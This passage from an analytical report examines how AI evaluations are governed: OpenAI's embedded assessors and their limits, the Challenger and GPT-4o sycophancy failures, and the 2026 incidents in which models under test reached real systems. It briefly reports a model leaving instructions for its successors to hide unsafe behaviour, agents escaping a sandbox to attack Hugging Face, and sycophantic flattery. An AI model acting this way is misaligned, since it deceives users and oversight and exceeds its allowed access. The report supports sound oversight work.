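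METR has the clearest freedom to choose its methods, since it can decide which behaviour to look for, analyse the records, and change its experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI and METR have agreed to limit the first phase to one training run, so METR might never see misbehaviour that occurred in a smaller run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had proposed in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of monitoring.

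Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test these claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Strong evaluations do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI had reason to be interested in the subject. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Specific claims make it easier to see whether Apollo has answered its question, but they also make it easier to miss a danger that none of them mentions, especially because Apollo has access only to agreed models and for agreed periods.

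Goodfire's work is more like a service to OpenAI. Goodfire will help the company monitor training and correct faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire may find problems that nobody else could, but the public cannot count on it for an independent assessment.

OpenAI let outsiders choose methods before this pilot. In November 2025, it described its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which "outside teams apply their own methods". The embedded assessors can see more of how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, but agreements on particular runs, claims and tests limit what they can examine.

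### Who may speak to the assessors

A few engineers may know about a flaw in an evaluation that no document mentions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She believed that only two of the four organisations were really able to interview staff.

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the researchers it speaks to.

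Suppose 200 employees work on training and evaluation, and ten of them know that a test has a serious flaw. If Apollo interviewed 20 people at random, it would have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one who knew. If OpenAI chose the 20, the chance would depend on whom it chose, and could be zero. That could happen even if OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, because it might list the people who built the test when the engineers who had noticed the flaw worked on another team.

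An employee might also be less willing to talk if the company has to be involved first. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting assessors speak to anyone willing, unless the company records a reason for refusing. It could still forbid discussion of trade secrets unrelated to the assessment.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo Research plans two public reports, one on incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limits as essential to the pilot.

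An extra restriction applies to information from employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This lets readers learn something from a refusal, but how much depends on how often OpenAI refuses for ordinary reasons. Suppose 20% of the statements Apollo wants to publish would embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI declines to confirm 90% of those. If it also declines 5% of harmless statements, a refused statement has about an 82% chance of being embarrassing. That chance falls to 43% if OpenAI declines 30% of harmless statements, and to 22% if it declines 80%. A company that treats nearly everything as confidential reveals little by refusing. Readers would learn more if Apollo could publish how many statements it had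 asked OpenAI to confirm and how many OpenAI had declined.

The right to publish is also an outside assessor's main source of influence. An internal specialist may be able to ask a risk officer to suspend a test, but an outsider usually has to persuade the company or embarrass it. Heavy redactions make both harder, because neither specialists nor the public can check the argument.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

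The announced terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx described the assessors' access as very narrow and said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee can follow a hint from one team to another, look through old discussions, and ask a colleague what a result means. An assessor who needs approval for each source is much more likely to find only what they knew to look for.

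Mother Jones argues that OpenAI has too much control over its assessments for them to be truly independent. In many cases, the company approves who joins the assessment teams and which staff they may interview, and it has given each assessing organisation different access and time. The magazine has an interest in the matter, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. But readers can check the criticism against the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published.

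OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. In its statement to NPR, OpenAI pointed out that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

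Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments as valuable work by credible organisations but insists that they do not keep Altman's promise. That seems the fairest reading. OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, and the pilot may well satisfy those commitments without providing employee-like access. The assessors can also publish criticism of the company, which most employees cannot do.

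Security explains some of the restrictions. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors access to technical information can increase the risk of leaks, and suggest limiting how long access lasts or having auditors work in a controlled environment. These measures could protect source code and model weights while letting auditors decide what to examine. Security is a weaker reason for the company to choose the interviewees, because a confidentiality agreement could remove much of the risk that an employee reveals an unrelated secret.

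### Payment and dependence

Assessors need money as well as access. According to a Stan Ventures summary of OpenAI's November 2025 account, OpenAI offered them funding or subsidised computing, and payment never depended on whether the results were favourable. OpenAI also reviewed drafts, which it said was to protect confidential or risky information, not to influence conclusions.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes one incentive to give a favourable verdict. But an assessor who wants another contract may still avoid offending the developer. A central fund could pay assessors, and an independent body could assign them to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment. This would work less well if only one or two organisations had the skills for a particular assessment, because the independent body would have little choice about whom to send.

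Philanthropy can make assessors less dependent on developers' money, but it creates other pressures. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term philanthropic commitments of at least a million dollars, and its leaders were spending much of their time raising money. It already had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. Even if donors paid for everything, Apollo would still need these companies' permission to study their unreleased models. A developer could therefore punish a critical report by withdrawing access.

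Some assessors also have commercial interests. Transluce offers Docent, software for analysing AI agents' behaviour, which developers might want to buy. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's reported interest shows that an assessor may be examining a company that could make the assessor's owners very rich by buying it.

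These ties blur the line between internal and external assessment. Schuett treats METR as an external auditor because it isn't part of the companies whose models it tests, although METR regards itself as a research organisation. He notes that METR would be an internal auditor under another definition, which depends on whether the evaluator has a contract with the company. An embedded assessor has a contract with the developer and works on its premises, so calling it "external" reveals little about its independence. It is more useful to know who selected it, who pays it, and what happens to its access after an unfavourable report.

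### A small supply of assessors

More access helps only if someone has time to examine the material. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, and return visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or left out important details.

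Apollo's pilot is larger, with six people for four months, or 24 person-months if all of them work on it full time. Giving the same attention once a year to each of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues compared would take 288 person-months, or 24 specialists working all year. They would test only Apollo's four claims, not biology tests, hacking tests or thresholds. Apollo had hired just five full-time staff in the six months before its December 2024 report.

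If a few organisations assess most of the large developers, a weak method from one assessor could become the accepted method everywhere, and a second opinion may come from people who trained with the first assessor. But an assessor who has worked with several developers can notice when one uses unusually weak tests. Developers could get some of the benefits of both experience and independence by hiring an experienced evaluator for the main assessment and a specialist from another field, such as clinical trials, to criticise its design.

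Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Requiring people to wait before moving between a developer and an assessor would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also exclude some of the people who know most about how developers test their models, and their knowledge would be out of date by the time the wait ended.

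## How a bad division of decisions shows itself

Because outside assessors are scarce, a developer's own staff and directors will often have to notice when the wrong people control its evaluation methods. Three failures suggest what they could look for. At NASA, managers set aside engineers' advice. OpenAI gave more weight to the results of user tests than to the doubts of expert testers. In the cybersecurity evaluations of 2026, neither the developers nor their contractor made sure a test environment was closed off from the internet.

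### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the contractor's work.

Approval to launch the space shuttle Challenger went through four levels. Contractors certified their parts in writing, then project managers at NASA's centres, the shuttle programme manager and finally a NASA associate administrator reviewed them. The top two levels formally held the decision, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they did not know about the main argument against launching, which managers below them had settled the night before.

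Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for the Challenger launch. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and gas had got past one of the seals. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

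Marshall's officials objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. George Hardy, a senior engineering official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, but using it meant opposing its customer. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30.

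About ten engineers joined the private discussion. Boisjoly and a colleague argued strongly against launching, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour. A senior vice president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening he felt he had to prove that they were not, and he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible, because five of the joints held on the day. The managers had changed how much evidence they needed to stop a launch, apparently without noticing. Nobody had the job of making this judgement about acceptable risk, which is the kind that Rudner and Douglas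 wrote about.

The engineers' case was also weaker at the time than it looks now. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Much of the argument compared that flight with the one at 53°F. The Presidential Commission later plotted O-ring damage against temperature. The plot of damaged flights alone shows no clear pattern, but the plot of all flights shows that every launch below 65°F had some damage and only three warmer ones did. The engineers understood the joint, but someone trained in statistics might have helped them persuade the managers.

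NASA's senior officials never had to weigh any of this. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to tell the managers one level above him. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about rough seas that might make NASA lose the boosters' parachutes, but didn't mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. Marshall's director heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He later testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

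Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. The failure at Thiokol and Marshall was that NASA's leaders either never heard about the override or heard it described as an agreement.

After an O-ring eroded in 1985, NASA restricted further launches until it had dealt with the problem. Mulloy alone decided to waive the restriction for six launches in a row, and neither Aldrich nor the associate administrator knew about the restriction or the waivers. The papers for Challenger's launch reviews did not mention the O-ring problems.

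### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman described another, long-standing disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

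NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring a booster's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that they relied on engineering judgement for crewed flights. Feynman asked why, in that case, their figure was so far from the engineers' judgement.

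NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The table shows how well each estimate fits that history, assuming every flight had the same risk, independent of the others.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses | Chance that the first 24 flights all return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% | 79% |
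| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in a million | 99.98% |

Two losses are consistent with the engineers' estimate and almost impossible under management's. But the 24 safe flights before Challenger could not have shown which estimate was right, because they were likely under both. By the same calculation as in the safeguard example, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so the flights Mulloy cited were much weaker evidence than they seemed.

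Engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure for the main engines, and those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A manager who asked only the manufacturer's engineers would have received an estimate more than 30 times lower than Marshall's. Such a wide disagreement was a sign that someone needed to examine how each group had reached its figure.

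Feynman also traced how NASA loosened a test for the main engines. Originally, a part qualified for a given running time if two samples had each lasted twice as long without failing. NASA had adopted this practice from the Federal Aviation Administration, which counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Then NASA found cracks in blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds.

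A limit of half that time, about 690 seconds, would have kept the original margin. Even that might have been too high, because the last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds. NASA defended the higher limit by pointing to one set of blades that had lasted 3,800 seconds without cracking, although two other sets that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. It also argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and under that definition no engine had failed.

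NASA adopted the new definition after the blades had cracked, without knowing whether cracks always grew slowly. The definition had some basis, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Challenger was due to finish its flight with an engine close to the new limit, so keeping the old rule would have caused immediate difficulties. An AI developer would be making a similar change if a model produced most of a set of dangerous instructions and the developer then redefined a dangerous answer as a complete set.

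### NASA's technical authority and its limits

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and created a safety office at its headquarters. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not obtained them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA transfer responsibility for the shuttle's technical requirements from the managers in charge of its schedule and budget to an independent technical authority. Only that authority would be able to waive the requirements, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

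NASA set up a technical authority along these lines in 2005, and later divided it into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Programme managers still run their programmes, but need an authority's agreement to depart from a requirement it is responsible for. Either side can take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring restriction six times by himself. The head of evaluation at the hypothetical AI developer similarly controls the scoring rule and has no responsibility for a product.

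The administrator can still overrule the specialists. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had fixed another problem with foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he knew about the objections, gave his reasons and took responsibility, none of which was true of NASA's top officials in 1986.

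A second limit is that the power to refuse waivers doesn't help if no rule covers the danger. NASA had no launch criterion for the joint's temperature, and Mulloy testified that the decision therefore required no waiver. Anthropic's evaluators could be in a similar position, because the company's policy doesn't specify which tests they must use.

Independent specialists can make the same mistake as the managers. Hardy, a senior engineering official, broadly agreed with Mulloy about what the data meant. He consulted several of his main advisers while Thiokol conferred, and none of them disagreed. If Hardy had been the technical authority that night, he might well have let the launch go ahead.

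### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and started withdrawing the update on Monday.

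OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is unusually frank about how the company made the decision. Before a release, staff ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, ran safety evaluations, and compared users' reactions to the old and new versions in small trials. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks".

The automated tests generally looked good, and most signs from the user trial were positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective impressions against good scores, and it released the update. It does not identify who made that decision. The behaviour in question was outside the three areas of risk that OpenAI's Safety Advisory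 Group covers.

In effect, the company had chosen between two methods without first deciding how much weight each should have. Only the safety evaluations could formally block a release, and they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged sycophantic behaviour and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

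There was also reason to distrust the user trial before anyone saw its results. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it now believes this probably helped make the model more agreeable. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on such feedback, so the trial could not independently check for this fault. Someone who knew how the company had trained the update and run the trial could have pointed this out in advance.

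Still, hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Then only about 23% of the updates that made them uneasy would be faulty, and withholding them all would waste a lot of good work. But treating release and withholding as the only options made the vague evidence easier to dismiss. OpenAI could have delayed the release for a week while someone asked the testers what felt wrong and wrote a test for it.

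OpenAI announced several changes:

- Each launch would need explicit approval of the model's behaviour, and hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could all block it.
- Staff would block a launch on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if the user trial looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers willing to give direct feedback.
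- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address the ranking of the methods more directly than a new sycophancy test alone would have. Such a test catches a fault that has already occurred, while letting testers' impressions block a launch might also catch a new one. The announcement does not specify who approves a model's behaviour, or what happens when that person and the testers disagree.

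The account comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and it appeared within a week of the withdrawal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects statements from OpenAI staff who stressed different causes. One pointed to the standing instructions the model launched with, and another to how the company had used feedback. OpenAI calls its explanation of the training fault an early assessment. Its description of the decision is more reliable, since it had no obvious reason to invent a warning that it then ignored.

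### Responsibility for the 2026 test environments

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that nobody had checked part of their evaluation method, whereas the people deciding at NASA and OpenAI had at least received conflicting advice. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had reached real computer systems during hacking tests run with Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees. The developers had intended the tests to run in a closed network, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

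Whether a model can use the internet during a hacking test is a choice of method, and evaluators knew that before the incidents. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that a test without internet access may not represent a realistic attack, since real attackers are normally online. OpenAI describes another series of tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access for this reason. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that those tests also led to unauthorised actions. Choosing the setting deliberately therefore did not make it safe, but the institute knew what it had chosen and could explain why.

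Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company's prompt told the model it had no internet access, but the network its contractor Irregular used for the tests was connected. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither side knew about it. The prompt would have been correct for a closed network, and the connection might have been acceptable in a test designed for it, so somebody needed to compare the two before testing started.

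Someone could have checked that easily, for example by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Finding the problem afterwards took far more work. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic started its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Those agents broke out of a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which is a different kind of failure. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs and found six that led to an incident. Staff reading runs at random would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

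Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular both missed chances to catch the error. They could have tested every route to the internet before starting, monitored the tests as they ran, and reviewed more of the transcripts or network logs. Because both could do these things, each could easily assume the other had. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that contracts for AI testing cover a particular engagement and not the infrastructure beneath it. According to NPR, outside evaluators also have no uniform rules, so no common standard assigned these checks to anyone.

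Irregular said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company also blamed an error in its background checks for a fictional target's name matching a real company's domain. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that its chief executive said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, and had corrected this the same day. That is the clearest statement of the contractor's role, and it came more than three months after Anthropic's disclosure.

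No single organisation was responsible for telling everyone affected, either. Irregular says it informed all four developers in late July, but they disclosed the issue separately, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In early August Irregular called the three cases then public "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether it had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A developer that read only the public statements could not have known whether its own test results were sound.

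Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It promised to secure every part of its evaluation process, including its connections with contractors, to monitor transcripts continuously, and to check its vendors more rigorously. It also concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system that runs its models. OpenAI announced work to strengthen the environments in which outside organisations test its models. Both companies said they would continue to work with Irregular.

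Accepting the whole responsibility is a sensible answer to a gap between two organisations, because it removes the temptation to rely on the other one. The company must still decide who inside it is responsible, and Anthropic does not name a person or role that must confirm a network is closed before a test begins. Irregular plans to document its set-ups better, monitor logs better and share information faster. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, criticised the company for giving neither dates nor named owners for these fixes. Without those details, outsiders cannot check whether the fixes have been made.

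### Warning signs

A developer could look for signs of the three failures before anything goes wrong. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions and doesn't prove that the division of decisions is bad.

| Sign | Cases that support it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the method, or the definition of failure, after seeing results, and the change is reassuring | Shuttle engine blades | The old rule really was measuring the wrong thing |
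| Managers overrule specialists, and those above them hear no reason or never learn of it | Challenger | The manager had authority to settle a minor point |
| Objectors have to prove that there is a danger | Challenger; GPT-4o, less clearly | The objection is vague and waiting would do real harm |
| One kind of evidence can never stop a release | GPT-4o | That kind of evidence has a poor record |
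| A threshold, setting or check has no named owner | 2026 test environments; Challenger, where no rule covered joint temperature | The owner exists, but the company hasn't published the name |
| A test or rule never stops anything | The six O-ring waivers; GPT-4o's behaviour tests, less clearly | Everything tested so far really was safe |

Some of these signs are much better supported than others. The first rests on one detailed case, although the evidence from clinical trials also suggests that researchers get more favourable results when they can choose their measure late. The last is the hardest to interpret, because every model would also pass a good test if all the models were safe.

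A developer can settle that doubt by running the test on something that should fail it. OpenAI, for example, could run its new sycophancy tests on the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew. If that version passed, the tests would be of little use. Similarly, staff could try out a check on the test environment by deliberately leaving one machine connected to the internet and seeing whether anyone reports it before the test begins.

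Outsiders can look for some of the signs in published documents. OpenAI doesn't say who approves its indicative thresholds, which matches the fifth sign, though the company may well have assigned the job internally. Unexplained overrides are much harder to see from outside. Even NASA's leaders missed the one at Thiokol, and reconstructing it took a presidential commission with the power to question witnesses.

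These cases were included only because they failed, so they can't show how often a particular division of decisions leads to failure. Suppose managers at a company overrule specialists in 40 of 200 release decisions, and two of those releases go badly. They follow the specialists in the other 160, and eight of those go badly. The failure rate is 5% either way. Someone who studied only the two failures that followed an override would find ignored warnings in both, and could easily conclude that overruling specialists caused them.

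Decisions that turn out well can show the same signs. All six shuttles that flew after Mulloy waived the O-ring restriction returned safely, and so did Discovery after Griffin overruled his chief engineer. Investigators rarely search the files of a flight or product that went well, so nobody knows how often those files would show uneasy testers, late changes of method or settings nobody was responsible for. To learn how seriously to take a sign, a developer would have to count how often it appears before all its releases, including the ones that cause no trouble.

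## Recording the choice and holding someone answerable

A developer can count warning signs across all its releases only if staff record how they chose each evaluation method, including the methods that caused no trouble. The developer also needs these records to hold anyone answerable for a bad choice. Each method should have a named owner, who gives reasons for choosing it before anyone sees the results. The record should also show who objected and who overruled them, and someone with power over the owner has to read it and act on it.

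### What accountability requires

The owner should be a person rather than a team, because teams merge and change members. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI's head of Preparedness had quietly left the role weeks earlier. A spokesperson said the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams. That may have been sensible, but anyone with a question about a particular test would have had to work out which team to ask. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework lists a Head of Preparedness again. The owner doesn't have to design the test. At the hypothetical developer, the head of evaluation owns the scoring rule even if a junior statistician proposed it, and should remain its owner until a named successor accepts that responsibility in writing.

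If the owner writes down the reasons for a scoring rule before testing, other people can check them against the results. For example, an owner might justify counting cheating runs as failures by saying that cheating is rare. The results from GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown that reason to be wrong, and the owner would have had to find a better one or change the rule openly. An owner who explains the rule only after testing can choose reasons that fit the results.

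Objectors should write their own entries. Before the Challenger launch, Marshall's director heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Two lines from Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, would have shown him that Boisjoly still opposed the launch. Whoever overrules an objection should reply in writing, so that a later reader can tell whether they considered it.

Consequences are harder to get right. If a board punishes evaluators whenever they miss a danger, they will learn to flag every model, since a needless delay attracts less blame. The board could instead judge how the owner made the choice. It would then penalize an owner for changing a scoring rule without recording it, even if the model proved harmless, but not for reporting a flaw in their own test. Anthropic reported gaps in its elicitation after its first year under its policy. Its staff would have had less reason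 to look for them if each gap had led to someone losing a bonus.

### How responsibility disappears

At many companies, specialists advise, a committee recommends and an executive decides. In a hypothetical case, a specialist tests a model with an old scaffold because the new one isn't ready, and mentions this on page 40 of a report. The committee reads a summary and recommends release, the chief executive agrees, and the model turns out to be dangerous.

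The specialist can truthfully reply that they disclosed the weakness and decided nothing. The committee only gave advice, based on the summary it received, and the chief executive followed the experts. Nobody decided that the old scaffold was good enough. The warning may not even have reached the chief executive. If it passed through three summaries, and each had a 70% chance of keeping it, the chief executive had about a 34% chance of reading it.

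One remedy is to make a named person responsible for the hidden assumption. Before the report goes to the committee, the head of evaluation would have to sign a statement that the old scaffold is adequate for this verdict. If they won't sign, the committee learns that the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, rather than that the model passed.

When people share a decision, each should record their own part in it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both approve its Risk Reports, and each could assume that the other has looked closely at the tests. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular made that kind of mistake about a network connection. If each officer wrote a few lines on what they had examined, readers could see whether anyone had checked the method. Committee members could also record their individual views, although some will speak less freely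 if their names are attached. The company could reduce that problem by showing names only to the board and its auditors.

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card can be a separate document or part of an existing report, such as a system card. It covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each subject, evaluators justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

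Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models to see how much of this evaluators already report. The reports were published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and others by outside evaluators. They gave a report 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limits of the findings | 1.30 |
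| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the company selected and paid them | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the facts readers need to judge conflicts of interest. Only three gave information about selection, conflicts or contracts, and they mostly described the people hired for human comparison groups rather than the main evaluators. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Practice also varied within companies, with the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

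None of the 20 reports explained when its findings would go out of date. An evaluator could say that a result no longer holds once the developer has trained the model further or changed the software around it (the scaffold). Readers would then have known to disregard GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score on a hacking test when a better scaffold became available.

These scores measure how thoroughly the evaluators reported, not how well they tested. A report can earn full marks for review by explaining why nobody reviewed the work. A badly chosen test could therefore have an excellent audit card, though a specialist reading the card would be more likely to notice the problem. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that small organisations may not have time to fill in a card and that readers can't easily verify its contents. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers have little time for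 evaluation reports and read them only at a high level, so the main users are other evaluators.

The proposal leaves a gap for someone inside a developer, because its six subjects cover the evaluators and their work but not the manager who approved the method or the colleague who objected to it.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a developer that relies on evaluations to argue that a model is safe would have to list and justify each assumption behind those evaluations. Outside experts would assess the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would reveal a new method of attack. If the experts found a justification inadequate for a high-risk system, development would stop.

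Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts about future models. Three extend the assumptions about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation from existing models to later ones. Two more are that precursor capabilities must appear first, and that they must appear early enough to give warning. The last two are that evaluators track everything that improves models, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power, and that their forecasts are accurate.

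Listing the assumptions separately shows how much a forecast depends on. If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be only 48%. To be 95% sure of all seven, a developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each. These figures are only a rough guide because the assumptions are related, and poor knowledge of how abilities develop would undermine several at once.

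Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the proposal strictly would have to stop a lot of development now. People who think the danger is small will see that as a decisive objection, but people who think it is large may see it as the point of the proposal. The experts who assess the justifications would have great power, and they would need a standard for what counts as adequate. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the assumptions should hold "with very high probability", but someone would still have to decide what probability is high enough.

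A developer can use the list without accepting the rule about stopping. Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify, because the results may be informative. They object only to using those results to argue that a model is safe. A company could adopt the same restriction internally by forbidding anyone to write "below the threshold" when an assumption has no evidence.

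### A sample record

The table is a record for an invented hacking evaluation at the hypothetical developer. It contains audit card entries, declared assumptions, and the company's internal decisions and objections. A real record would give people's names as well as their roles.

| Date | Subject | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Question | Could the model break into a small company's network without expert help? |
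| 2 March | Owner | Head of evaluation |
| 2 March | Method | 40 tasks, with five attempts at each. One success solves a task. Ten solved tasks put the model above the threshold. |
| 2 March | Reason | An attacker needs to succeed only once. Ten is low because the chief executive considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm. |
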